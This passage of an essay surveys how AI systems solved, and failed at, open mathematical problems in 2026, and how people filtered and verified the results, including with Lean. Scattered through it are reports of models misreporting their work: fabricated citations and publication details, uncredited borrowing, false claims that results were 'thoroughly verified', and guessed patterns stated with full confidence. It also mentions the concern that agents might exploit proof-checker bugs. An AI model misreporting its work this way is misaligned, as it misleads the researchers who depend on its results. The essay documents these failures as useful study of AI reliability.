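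The person who knew the construction best did this decomposition, but the model still had to find a replacement for the geometric series. In a geometric series each term is m times the one before, and these relations cause the coincidences among sums that Rajagopal needed. The model took numbers u₁, …, uᵣ whose short sums never coincide and added m·u₁, …, m·uᵣ to the set. The new set has about half as many of the useful relations, few other relations of low order, and no exponentially large members. Rajagopal calls the idea original and says he would have been proud to find it after a week or two. Gowers rates the whole result as a reasonable chapter of a combinatorics PhD and adds that it relied heavily on Rajagopal's framework.

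### Proof or counterexample

In the same month OpenAI announced a much bigger result, with even less human help. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. In 1946 Erdős showed that a carefully scaled square grid gives slightly more than a constant multiple of n. He conjectured that no arrangement does substantially better, so the number of pairs is at most n^(1+o(1)), where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by constructing sets with at least n^(1+ε) pairs for a fixed ε above zero. In the tidied proof that Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026) published in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. Will Sawin soon raised it to 0.014.

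OpenAI (2026) had been testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems and had not singled this one out. The model had no scaffold to search through strategies. Scott Aaronson writes in *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance* that his former student Lijie Chen simply gave the model the problem. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the team asked the model whether Erdős was right.

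That neutral question left the hardest choice to the model. Most experts believed the conjecture and had spent their effort trying to prove it. By contrast, Arul Shankar found that a significant majority of the model's recorded reasoning went into looking for a counterexample. (OpenAI showed outside experts only an edited version.)

The counterexample starts from Erdős's grid, whose points correspond to the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi with a and b whole. The model replaced these with the integers of larger number systems. Each element of such a system has f complex coordinates, and each coordinate is a point in a plane. If an element u has length 1 in every coordinate, then x and x + u are one unit apart in every coordinate, so they stay one unit apart when you keep only one. As f grows, the number of points grows no faster than Bᶠ for some constant B, and the number of unit pairs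 grows at least as fast as Aᶠ. If A is larger than B, the number of pairs exceeds the number of points by a fixed power. The difficulty is finding number systems with enough elements like u, and known theorems from algebraic number theory supply them.

Sawin explains why people missed this. The natural way to generalise the grid is to fix one number system and take more and more of its points. This gives Erdős's original bound again, whichever system you pick, so it gives no reason to try a sequence of systems. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample and thought of letting the systems grow, but considered that "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

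Gowers suggests measuring how hard such a proof is by counting the bits in the shortest list of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. If the list has k bits and the reconstruction takes time t, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t, because an expert without hints could try all 2ᵏ lists. He thinks the list for the unit distance problem is fairly short. The first hint is "look for a counterexample", which is formally a single bit but counts for more because it would have surprised almost everyone. Gowers had thought a little about the problem, but he considered the conjecture unlikely to be false and never thought of trying to disprove it.

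The measure is useful here because steering consists largely of hints, and by all accounts the model received none. Melanie Matchett Wood believes that the experts who studied the proof would have found a counterexample if someone had assembled them a month earlier to look for one. Nobody had a reason to do so. If she is right, mathematicians were held back by their unwillingness to spend time on an unlikely direction, which a model can easily be set to explore. Tsimerman warns, though, that people are always tempted to call a proof obvious once it is finished.

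Two months later OpenAI gave its model that first bit. The cycle double cover conjecture is about networks of points joined by links. A bridge is a link whose removal cuts off part of the network. The conjecture is that every network without a bridge has a list of loops that together use each link exactly twice. Press reports said it was 50 years old, but *Some Early Results by Tutte Regarding the Cycle Double Cover Conjecture* (Zhang, 2026) cites a letter from the graph theorist Bill Tutte that makes it at least 80.

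OpenAI's *Prompt used for "A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture"*, which gives the full instructions to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, tells the model to assume that a complete affirmative proof exists. This stops the model from replying that the problem is open, but it also rules out the answer that the conjecture is false. The assumption was correct. Expert opinion also favored the unit distance conjecture, which turned out to be false, so the same instruction there would have had the model try to prove a false statement.

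The rest of the prompt explains how to run a search with up to 64 agents, without supplying a lemma or favouring a proof strategy. The instructions are to start with very different approaches, keep most agents from knowing which one is currently favoured, and abandon a route that stalls at a lemma as hard as the conjecture. The prompt also lists errors to check for, and whoever wrote that list knew how attempts on this problem tend to fail. The errors include a "loop" that uses a link twice, a simplification that creates a bridge, and an argument that quietly assumes an equivalent of the conjecture.

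The resulting proof is short. François Jaeger had shown that one can label each link of a bridgeless network with a nonzero triple of bits so that the labels at every point add up to zero. Geelen (2026) explains in *OpenAI's proof of the Cycle Double Cover Theorem* that the model used linear algebra to turn these labels into pairs of colours, with every colour appearing an even number of times at every point. The links of each colour then split into loops. Since each link has two colours, it lies in exactly two loops.

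### Who keeps the attempt going?

OpenAI also used the prompt to forbid the model from giving up, telling it to keep launching new rounds when approaches failed and to "spend at least 8 hours on this before even thinking of returning". Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American in *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* that most of the prompt was there to get the model to put in the effort. Many mathematicians have seen models try to avoid a hard problem by citing other people's failed attempts.

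The run took just under an hour, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reportedly solves a 50-year-old math problem*, so the eight-hour minimum did not determine how long the model worked. It may still have kept the model from stopping after the first few failures, but testing that would require runs without the instruction.

Sumner gave his encouragement in person. The zeros of the zeta function describe how the primes are distributed, and the Riemann hypothesis claims that all the relevant zeros lie on one vertical line. Mathematicians had proved this for at least 41.6 percent of them, and Claude raised the figure to 67.2 percent.

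Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes two sessions. In the first, Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner then told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents, other instances of the model that each did part of the work. Two developed the key ideas, 13 contributed to those ideas, 30 tried to find new ones and failed, 13 checked arguments, and two helped write the paper. Sumner mostly sent variants of "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

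Anthropic thinks these messages helped Claude overcome its initial scepticism, which may have come from training text about how hard open problems are and how limited AI is. This is plausible, and the company used similar encouragement when Claude disproved another famous conjecture, the Jacobian conjecture. But the second session also used far more computation than the first, so it is hard to tell how much the encouragement helped.

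Sumner's messages didn't steer the model, and he couldn't have steered it. A program could have sent the same messages. But the work would have ended after 650 failures if Sumner hadn't decided to go on. A program could not so easily have decided whether an attempt with that record deserved another day and a half of computing, although Sumner doesn't appear to have had a mathematical reason for his decision either.

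Claude also changed the target. Sumner had asked for the Riemann hypothesis, so measured by yield, his attempt failed. Claude recognised that the new bound was worth having, searched 54 papers to see whether anyone had already found it, offered to write it up, and recommended that a human number theorist check it. These decisions about what to pursue and when to stop are part of the research objective, and Sumner had delegated them without planning to. The new target was much smaller. James Maynard, a number theorist at Oxford, told Scientific American that he saw no path from these methods to the hypothesis. Even a figure of 100 percent would allow a few exceptions. The proof that Alpöge and Claude found in November started from a different argument.

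In the next case, software kept the work going. The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are bits and whose values lie between 0 and 1. A bit's influence measures how much the value tends to change when that bit flips. As Aaronson (2026) states it in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, the conjecture is that if such a polynomial has degree d and its value varies appreciably, then some bit has influence at least 1 divided by a polynomial in d, however many bits there are.

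Aaronson and Andris Ambainis wanted this result because a quantum algorithm that reads few bits outputs yes with a probability given by a low-degree polynomial. If an influential bit always exists, an ordinary computer can read it, then the next influential one, and soon estimate that probability for most inputs. Quantum computers therefore can't have an exponential advantage, in the number of bits they must read, on yes-or-no questions about random data. In 2019 Aaronson had publicised an attempted proof that turned out to be wrong.

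The company Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in November 2026. According to PSI's *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026), an in-house research system found it using instances of a non-public Anthropic model. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026) reports that the system surveyed known results, proposed approaches, checked intermediate steps and completed a proof on the third day. It then improved the proof twice, and each version passed verification in Lean.

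People chose the problem. Aaronson and Ambainis had posed it and proved why the answer would matter, researchers had long ranked it among the central problems of the field, and PSI deployed its system specifically to look for a proof. The system then selected what to try over the three days.

A scaffold can make up for a weaker model. After OpenAI's result, Google's team gave the unit distance problem to Stellar Colosseum, the system that had worked on the Boolean function conjecture, running it on Gemini 3.1 Pro without internet access. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) reports that the run took 15 rounds, and that the software carried partial results, objections and failed attempts from each round to the next. The system reached the central structure of OpenAI's construction, which OpenAI's model had produced in one go. However, Google's team had the advantage of already knowing that an AI could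 solve the problem.

Persistence is therefore the easiest human contribution to replace. A sentence in a prompt, a non-mathematician or a loop with a notebook can provide it. Each keeps the model working towards a target that somebody has already judged worth the effort.

### After the model stops

The Banach space problems show how much work remains after a good raw proof. Antonio and Pablo Acuaviva used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and specialists picked the five main problems: Tomasz Kania proposed two, Kevin Beanland two, and Antonio Acuaviva one. A separate automatic pipeline picked its own problems. The answer to Kania's first question is yes: every infinite-dimensional complex normed space contains an infinite sequence of unit vectors whose distances from one another all exceed 1 by some fixed margin, even after any of them is multiplied by a complex number of absolute value 1.

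One of Beanland's problems came out of a 2008 paper of his, in which he wanted to extend a classification of operators but lacked a fact about duality. The other came from his attempts to combine two existing theories, and he had asked about a special case of it on the website MathOverflow in 2016. He knew which missing facts would be useful because he had worked on the surrounding theory for years.

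The first four outputs were essentially correct and needed no substantial mathematical repair. *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild* lists what did need fixing: unnatural presentation, a misattributed theorem, imprecise citations, small errors, and steps the model called immediate that still needed an argument.

The fifth problem asks whether a particular space of functions, L_p(L_1), is "primary", meaning that whenever it splits into two pieces, at least one piece has the same structure as the whole. Antonio Acuaviva had included it partly as a technical test and hardly expected a solution. The model found the right overall structure for the proof and most of the details, but it used some terms before defining them and only sketched some parts. The Acuavivas had to reorganise the argument and fill in those parts. Length seems to have been the main difficulty, since the finished proof is about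 50 pages long and none of the other four is longer than about 20.

Checking the proofs took more effort than generating them. For Kania's first problem, the model produced two substantially different proofs, and the Acuavivas printed only one because they had not yet checked the other thoroughly enough.

People also improved the unit distance proof. OpenAI's model had used several primes and carefully balanced two growing quantities. Sawin saw that a single prime was enough. The published version fits in a few pages, which Victor Wang thinks made it easier to find volunteers to check it. The mathematicians also cited closely related earlier ideas that the model had not credited. In the zeta case, Anthropic later revised its report to credit Aryan, whose earlier work Claude's result also drew on.

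Geelen wrote his account of the cycle double cover proof to clarify it for himself. *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture by OpenAI* (2026), another exposition, describes how the theorem relates to similar problems. A stronger conjecture, about drawing networks on surfaces, now follows for networks in which every point has three links, but it remains open in general.

This work is much harder when the proofs are long and numerous. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central statement about which optimisation problems are hard even to approximate. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports that almost no human had yet understood any of them. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards that conjecture for years. She found the paper so badly written that she could read it only with AI help.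 She had to ask OpenAI's model to state clearly what one key component achieved, and the model assembled its answer from claims scattered across the paper.

### The attempts nobody announces

These cases came to public attention because they worked. The Acuavivas chose which outputs to publish, so four nearly finished proofs out of five doesn't mean a success rate of 80 percent. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade, at a cost of less than $2,000 each. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that the company hadn't said on how many other problems it had spent $2,000 and got nothing. Aaronson likewise assumes that hundreds of failures lie behind the unit distance result, though he points out that human mathematicians don't announce their failures either.

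Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians who checked that result, observes that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from trying whole lists of problems and solving some of them. A mathematician usually picks a few questions out of curiosity and tries to understand them deeply. Working through a list makes a low success rate tolerable. It also makes the choice of problems depend partly on the model, because people decide what goes on the list but the announced problems are the ones the model solved.

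Unsuccessful attempts also take up people's time, because many look like successes. In her remarks for Alon and colleagues, Wood expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to find a correct one. In the second First Proof test, at least one system solved most of the ten problems, but the test also produced what Scientific American calls "copious amounts of garbage".

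Even a tally of correct solutions can mislead. Gowers recalls that many early AI "solutions" to Erdős problems were found in the literature or deduced easily from known results. New solutions can also overlap. Within five days of the proof for Problem 728, AI systems solved Problems 729 and 401. People then noticed that small changes to the same argument settle all three, so a tally would count roughly one idea as three successes.

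A common explanation in the spring for the models' successes was that they were solving problems with short solutions that people had overlooked. This fits Problem 728, the unit distance problem and the cycle double cover conjecture quite well, but it fits the autumn's results badly. Moshkovitz describes the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture as inventing a "completely new bizarre code", which is more than a short solution her field had overlooked. Gowers had bet in May that such proofs would come soon. The unannounced failures make it hard to say how often a model succeeds without steering, but they are no reason to discount its best results.

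## Who separates correct results from wrong ones?

When a model works through a long list of problems, most of its answers are wrong, and someone has to find the correct ones. Filtering comes before verification and can tolerate some mistakes. A wrong answer that gets through takes a specialist an afternoon to check, and a correct one that is rejected may be lost, as nearly happened to the theorem that Lackenby rescued from a rejected draft. Verification has to be more reliable because other mathematicians will build on the results that pass.

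An answer can fail because its proof is wrong, but even a correct proof may answer a different question from the intended one or repeat a result published decades ago. Close reading catches only the wrong proofs. A reader has to know why the question was asked to notice that the proof answers a different one, and somebody has to search the literature to find the earlier result.

### From 700 problems to four new answers

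Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, give the full account of Aletheia's run through the Erdős list. The number of survivors fell at each stage:

| What remained | Who or what did the sorting | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Problems listed as open | | 700 |
| Answers passed on to people | Aletheia's own checker | 212 |
| Candidates for expert review | Mathematicians on the team | 27 |
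| Correct answers to the intended question | Specialists | 13 |
| Answers not already in the literature | Specialists and literature searches | 4 |

The team graded 200 of the 212 answers. The proof was wrong in 137 of them. Another 50 were technically correct but didn't answer the question Erdős had meant to ask. The remaining 13 did answer it correctly, but nine of those solutions were already in the literature, which left four new results. People therefore graded about 50 answers for each new result, and the team rated the new results as minor.

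Of the 200 proofs the checker approved, 137 were wrong, so it would be useless as a verifier. It worked fairly well as a filter, because people didn't have to look at the other 488 problems. The number of good answers it rejected is harder to know, because people graded only those it approved.

Even the count of new results is uncertain, and it can fall whenever someone finds one of the solutions in an older paper. The abstract of the February version gives five new solutions and eight known ones, but the detailed results give four and nine. The team had already lowered the abstract's count of new solutions once, after reclassifying the answer to Problem 935 as a rediscovery.

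Some of the known answers were little more than references. Problem 1105 is to find how many colours one can use on the links of a complete network without creating a copy of a given pattern whose links all have different colours. Aletheia's answer only cited and summarised two earlier works. It also included made-up publication details for one of them, which was still unpublished and already mentioned on the website. Such an answer is still useful, because it tells people that a problem listed as open has already been solved. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed "open" because they were obscure rather than difficult.

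All three kinds of failure came up in Problem 75. It asks for an infinite network that needs uncountably many colours if joined points must have different colours, but whose finite pieces all contain large independent sets. Aletheia answered it correctly by applying a theorem from 2020. Another internal model then tried a harder version, in which every finite piece must have an independent set containing at least a fixed fraction of its points.

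That model built a network whose points are pairs (x, y) with x before y in some ordering, and joined (x, y) to (y, z). To find a large independent set in a finite piece with n pairs, one can toss a coin to mark each element that occurs in them "left" or "right", then keep the pairs whose first element is left and whose second is right. Two joined pairs can't both survive, because the element they share would have to be both right and left. Each pair survives with probability one quarter, so some sequence of tosses keeps at least n/4 of them.

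This part of the proof is correct, but another step was invalid, and the team had to repair it by assuming the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that can't be proved or disproved from the usual axioms. The team then found essentially the same argument in a 1982 paper by Erdős and two co-authors. They had trouble telling from the logs whether the model had rediscovered the proof or copied it. After consulting outside experts, they learned that the question itself was faulty. The website had copied it accurately from a 1995 paper, but Erdős had left out his own limit on how many points the network may have, and the model's network exceeds that limit.

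### Asking a model to check

Models can do some of this reading if the request is specific enough. In *The AI Research Assistant*, Bui-Thanh (2026) describes reviewing a draft in which two of his students estimated the error in a method for approximating integrals. He asked an AI system to check one of their proofs, and it replied, "I have carefully checked your proof, and it looks correct!" The praise made him suspicious, so he told it to follow the derivation and check the algebra of every step. It then produced a detailed report that greatly sped up his review.

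Checking of this kind also exposed a mistake. The students had guessed a general formula, which failed when the model tested it for n = 3. Bui-Thanh then asked for the right formula. The model's answer included a statement that it had been thoroughly verified, but the factorials were missing. A second system gave the correct formula. Bui-Thanh knew which one to believe because he had checked each algebraic step himself.

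### Checking without expertise

Jaideep Sai Padhi of Purdue University had much less mathematical training, having taken only a single university course in multivariable calculus. Between June and August 2026 he and Claude solved five challenge problems set by the combinatorialist Doron Zeilberger and his collaborators, and made partial progress on two more. In *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics*, Padhi (2026) reports that Claude supplied the ideas, the proofs and every line of code. Padhi chose the problems, ran all the computations on machines that Claude couldn't access, decided when to abandon an approach, and looked for errors. He calls his main contribution "adversarial rather than generative".

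One of the problems concerns Chomp, a game played on a rectangular bar of chocolate. Players take turns eating a square along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever eats the poisoned top-left square loses. Zeilberger, who lists his computer as a co-author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad, had asked for a bar with at least three winning opening moves, and the 10 by 42 bar has exactly three.

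Padhi's checking protocol grew out of mistakes it would have prevented. Its main rule is to compare every derivation with a number known from an independent source, as early and with as little work as possible. Agreement between two parts of the same construction doesn't count. In one case, Claude had produced a chain of five reductions, each checked only against the one before. A twenty-line script then compared the end of the chain with seven known values, two of which had not been used to build the chain, and all seven matched.

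A second rule is to try any new tool on a solved problem before trusting it on an open one. Such a test revealed that a routine in a computer algebra library failed on the library's own documented examples. Padhi also labels each claim by the evidence for it. "Proved" means there is a complete argument, "machine-verified" means a computer has confirmed an identity exactly over a stated range, and "supported" means only that a pattern fits the data so far.

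The paper's catalogue of errors shows why he needed these rules. In one search, the program looked for a recurrence, a formula that gives each term of a sequence from earlier terms. It guessed the general shape of the formula and solved a large system of linear equations for the coefficients. A fault in the program's division turned every entry of the system into numerical noise. Such a system almost never has a solution, so the program reported that no recurrence existed at any size it tried. A correct program would have given the same report if no recurrence had existed.

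Another error, a wrong sign in an equation for an exponential factor, spoiled two days of output. Padhi and Claude diagnosed it by noticing that the discrepancy was exactly twice a known term, as happens when a program adds something it should subtract.

The third error was a false pattern in Chomp positions with three full rows of b squares above a column of q single squares. For each b, the player to move loses for exactly one value of q. As b goes from 2 to 6, that value is 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which fits the formula 2b − 3. At b = 7 the formula gives 11, but the correct value is 12. Claude reported patterns like this one with the same confidence as identities it had verified symbolically.

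Padhi writes that comparison with an independently known quantity caught every error in the catalogue, and that inspection caught none. This is not very surprising, since someone with one calculus course was unlikely to catch many errors by reading. The catalogue also can't include errors that nobody noticed. His method works best when a computer can confirm the answer directly, as with the three winning moves in Chomp. Another of his five solutions rests on a long proof about random walks. His numerical tests support that theorem much better than they support its proof, because a proof of a true statement could contain a wrong step and still pass all of them.

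### Thirty referees and 39 proofs

Someone usually has to read the proof to catch a wrong step of that kind. The checking in the second First Proof test was unusually careful. The mathematicians who contributed the ten problems already had proofs of at most eight pages. They first tried the problems on several public models with a 30-minute limit, and the models solved none of them.

One of the four systems was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, given a single prompt for each problem. Two others, ProofCouncil from a team mostly at ETH Zürich and a scaffold from UCLA, ran mainly on the same model. The fourth, Princeton's Momus, used Gemini 3.1 Pro. The organisers gave the answers animal names such as Ocelot and Badger to hide which system had written them, and at least two referees read each answer.

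Abouzaid and colleagues graded proofs on a four-grade scale, and the top two grades counted as a pass. Referees chose between minor and major revisions by asking whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix the fault without a second review. A correct and comprehensible proof could not fall below minor revisions, however bad its writing or citations.

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected | Computing cost |
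|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| UCLA scaffold | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

Seventeen of the 39 answers passed. ProofCouncil gave only nine answers because server errors kept it from answering Problem 6, and the Momus team reported that timeouts had corrupted parts of its run. The UCLA scaffold cost about forty times as much as a plain prompt and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil gained something from its extra spending, passing six problems, including one on random heat flow that it solved by a method the contributors hadn't used.

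The failures were often hard to see. Referees found that the answers tended to explain routine steps in great detail and pass quickly over the hardest ones, sometimes citing "standard arguments". On the heat-flow problem, ChatGPT cited a theorem as if it held everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere (outside a set of measure zero). Closing that gap was the whole difficulty of the problem. On Problem 4, ChatGPT quoted a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove, and attributed it to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had contributed the problem. The paper contains no such theorem. The UCLA scaffold proved a weaker theorem than the one Problem 4 asked for.

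An answer could also pass without crediting the work it drew on. For Problem 2, ProofCouncil adapted an earlier proof by Richard Schwartz, in places line by line, without citing him. The UCLA answer kept the labels T, B, D and H from his paper and did not cite him either. Both answers passed, although the organisers note that a journal would probably have rejected a human submission at once for borrowing as ProofCouncil did.

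Problem 3 is to find the probabilities p for which a certain inequality always holds. ProofCouncil proved the inequality for p = 1/k, where k is any whole number, and for p = 2/k when k is at least 6. It also found counterexamples for nearly all p above one third. The human solution covers every p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. Neither result settles the question, so ProofCouncil's pass was for correct new mathematics and would not count towards the yield.

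The paper lists the models' costs to the dollar, and ChatGPT's ten proofs cost less than $12 each on average. It gives no total cost for the refereeing. About 30 experts did most of the refereeing at a two-day meeting at Harvard, and each received "modest research funding". If they all worked both days, they spent about sixty days in total on 39 proofs of at most twelve pages each.

Near misses took up much of the referees' effort. One answer to Problem 8, from ProofCouncil, wrongly attributed a key fact to the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a lot of time trying to prove it. They came up with some ideas, but the answer was still rejected. One referee estimated that an expert would need two days to a week to repair ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 10.

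### What Lean settles

Lean can take over the close reading. The proof has to be in code first, and since 2025 models have become able to write that code themselves. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard and others, explains what such a check is worth when an AI wrote the code. It sets out four tests:

1. The formal statement says what the mathematicians mean.
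2. The code compiles.
3. The theorem that the code proves is exactly that statement.
4. Lean's logic really accepts the proof.

Machines can carry out the last three. The first needs people who understand both Lean and the subject.

The post's main example is OpenAI's October release, which it puts at 722 papers, well above the 372 results of 6 October. Three papers that came without Lean code have since been retracted because of a sign error. But accompanying Lean code doesn't guarantee much either. The post, as quoted on Mastodon by theHigherGeometer (2026), says that 290 of the theorems have Lean code, and that in about 38 cases the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, in full generality, but the headline theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code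 proved the main theorem, but a reader who saw the code and didn't open it could easily have assumed it did.

A program can detect a mismatch between two formal statements, but it can't check whether a formal statement matches what a mathematician meant. If someone had translated Problem 75 into Lean exactly as Erdős printed it in 1995, a proof could have passed every check and still answered the wrong question. Lean also can't determine whether a result is new.

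The fourth test looks less safe than it used to, because in 2026 AI agents became good at finding faults in Lean's kernel. The kernel is the small program that accepts or rejects every Lean proof, so a fault in it could let through a proof of something false. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) links to two reports on kernel bugs from August alone. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, responded by supplying it with four additional kernels, so that a proof exploiting a fault in one would probably fail in another.

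Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with a formal proof that they can't accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean. Some people had worried that an AI agent might exploit a bug because that is easier than finding a proof. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked to.

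### Seventeen million lines in a day

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge and Claude found filled 175,187 files, too many for any referee to read. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified it as correct the day after the proof appeared.

The statement was the easy part because mathlib already contained a formal version of the hypothesis that experts had checked carefully. Alpöge's theorem had to match it. A correct statement has to exclude the trivial zeros of the zeta function at −2, −4, −6 and so on, as well as the point 1, where the function is undefined in ordinary mathematics but Lean assigns it a value. Volunteers put the official statement in a separate file that depended only on mathlib, and two independent programs then confirmed that Alpöge's code proved exactly that statement.

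The other checks looked for code that appears to prove a theorem but doesn't. For example, a Lean file can declare any statement as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. Rubinstein scanned the source for such assumptions and confirmed that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. He compiled every file and checked it with Lean's kernel. He also used nanoda, a kernel written by a different programmer, to check the 1,484,729 definitions and lemmas the theorems depend on.

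In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) also rules out a doctored copy of mathlib, which could define the zeta function as something simpler. He compared all 8,322 compiled files in the proof's copy with the official ones, byte for byte. On the day of the announcement, the proof checker nanoda accepted the whole proof in under half an hour.

Claude had found the proof and written one of the kernels that accepted it, and both Rubinstein and Sutherland ran their checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Relying on Claude's opinion of the proof would therefore be a serious weakness, but the verdict doesn't depend on it. Other people wrote nanoda and Lean's official kernel, dozens of volunteers compiled the code, and anyone can rerun Rubinstein's scripts.

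Once the statement was fixed, the proof could be replaced. On 25 November Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude posted a new proof of the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein's group could check it without working out what had changed. They confirmed that the statements were identical and ran six kernels on the new code, which took five hours and found no errors.

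Explaining the proof is much slower. Rubinstein's human-readable account, which he is writing with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It derives the hypothesis from an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes, and it reduces that bound to thirteen numbered hypotheses in classical language. It proves none of the thirteen outright. The Lean code leaves no doubt that the theorem is true, but on paper the argument still has thirteen gaps. (Whether an opaque proof is worth having is a separate question.)

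### People and AI writing Lean together

Most theorems have no formal statement that experts have already checked, so somebody has to write one. Collins, Frieder and colleagues (*Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, 2026) studied how people do this with AI. They gave each of seven people with some knowledge of Lean six ordinary written proofs to formalise, three with any tools they liked and three without. They counted a formalisation as correct only if both the statement and the proof were right.

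With the AI tools, the probability of a correct formalisation rose by 0.30 (95 percent confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The tools had no significant effect on the time taken, but the estimate was so imprecise that they could have saved or added most of an hour per problem. Five of the seven participants did most of the formalising themselves and used AI to complete lines or find lemmas. One participant handed most of the work to AI, edited the result only occasionally, and solved one problem out of six. That person also had little experience of Lean or mathematics, which may explain most of the low score.

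Collins and colleagues also surveyed 31 students and researchers in late 2025. Of the 27 who gave usable answers about their preferences, 18 wanted to keep creative or strategic control when working with AI, and four never wanted to use it. About 70 percent wanted AI to automate core parts of formalisation, and about 41 percent mentioned using it to discover proofs. Their most common complaint was that the tools were unreliable.

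The tools have changed a great deal since then. By November 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) offered instructions that any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can use to verify their own papers. Mathematicians who do this at least know what they meant to prove. But when a model produces the theorem, the proof and the code, a person still has to decide what the theorem should have been, as people on the Erdős forum did for Problem 728 after the first proof came in.

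## What changes when software picks the problems?

In the cases so far, people picked the problem, or at least chose the list that a model worked through. In 2026 three groups of mathematicians reported on software that finds open questions by itself, attempts them and records what happened. "Picking a problem" can mean three different jobs, and how much of the research goal such software takes over depends on which of them it does.

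*Posing* a question means asking one that nobody has asked before. *Harvesting* means finding a question that someone has already written down and restating it so that a solver can attempt it without the original paper. *Ranking* means deciding which harvested questions to attempt and in what order. Nathanson posed the questions about sums that Gowers gave to ChatGPT. Gowers harvested them and also ranked them, since he was looking for questions that might be easy.

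### Three files and a counter

Bolzano is an open-source scaffold from Charles University in Prague. The same eight people described it in two papers, both with the main title *Bolzano*. In the first, Balko, Grebík and colleagues (2026) used it on eight problems they had chosen themselves. In the second, Zámečník, Kripner and colleagues (2026) ran it on about 3,800 problems that software had extracted from papers.

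The system works in rounds. Each round begins with one or more provers, which are calls to a language model with instructions to look for proofs, counterexamples and special cases. Provers in the same round get the same task and have no access to one another's answers. A verifier, which is another model call, checks all the answers for errors and unjustified steps and selects what to keep.

Only the verifier can edit the three documents that carry the work from one round to the next. One contains notes, including failed approaches and conjectures, another contains detailed candidate proofs, and the third is a short status report for the researcher. A summarizer then writes a brief account of the round for later agents. The program starts another round unless it has reached a preset limit.

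Between episodes, the objective is stored in a problem statement, three text files and a counter. The counter alone determines when the work stops, so a run that has used all its rounds is marked "completed" even if it solved nothing. This is crude, but it deals with one known weakness of models. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, reports that models tend to give up on such problems before making substantive progress. Bolzano's program starts the second round even if the results of the first were discouraging.

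The shared files can also preserve mistakes. If the verifier accepts a wrong lemma, later agents may repeat it with increasing confidence.

In the first study, a researcher could add instructions between rounds. Pavel Hubáček asked Bolzano whether a class of search problems stays the same when an algorithm may use the answer to one search to set up the next. After four rounds, Bolzano had the right construction and a flawed proof that the answer is no. Hubáček told it to discard its case analysis and gave it a different strategy, and four more rounds produced a nearly complete proof. Balko and colleagues graded this result as a collaboration. They graded five of the eight results as essentially autonomous. That seems generous for at least one of them, a theorem in game theory, because a researcher had pointed out the direction of the proof. They acknowledge that choosing the right problem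 is a significant human contribution.

In one of the eight cases, the software, Bolzano, did a little of the problem-posing. A conjecture from a 2020 workshop concerned several functions on the same set, no two of which agree at any point. The aim is to split the set into a bounded number of parts so that, within each part, no two functions ever share an output value. The conjecture assumed that for each value, at least one of the functions takes it no more than n times. This is enough for two functions. Bolzano found that with three, one function can avoid the values that the others use, which satisfies the assumption without restricting the other two. It turned this into a counterexample and proposed a better assumption, that for each value and each *pair* of functions, at least one of the pair takes it no more than n times. Under that assumption, it proved that k functions need at most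 2nk(k − 1) + 1 parts.

The new question was a good one, but it was a repair to a question that a person had posed. (Whether AI can judge which wholly new questions are worth asking needs evidence of a different kind.)

### 3,800 attempts

For the second study, agents with web access searched papers for explicit open questions. They checked whether each question was answered later in the same paper or in subsequent literature, and dropped any they found had been answered. For each remaining question, they wrote a self-contained task with the necessary definitions and assumptions.

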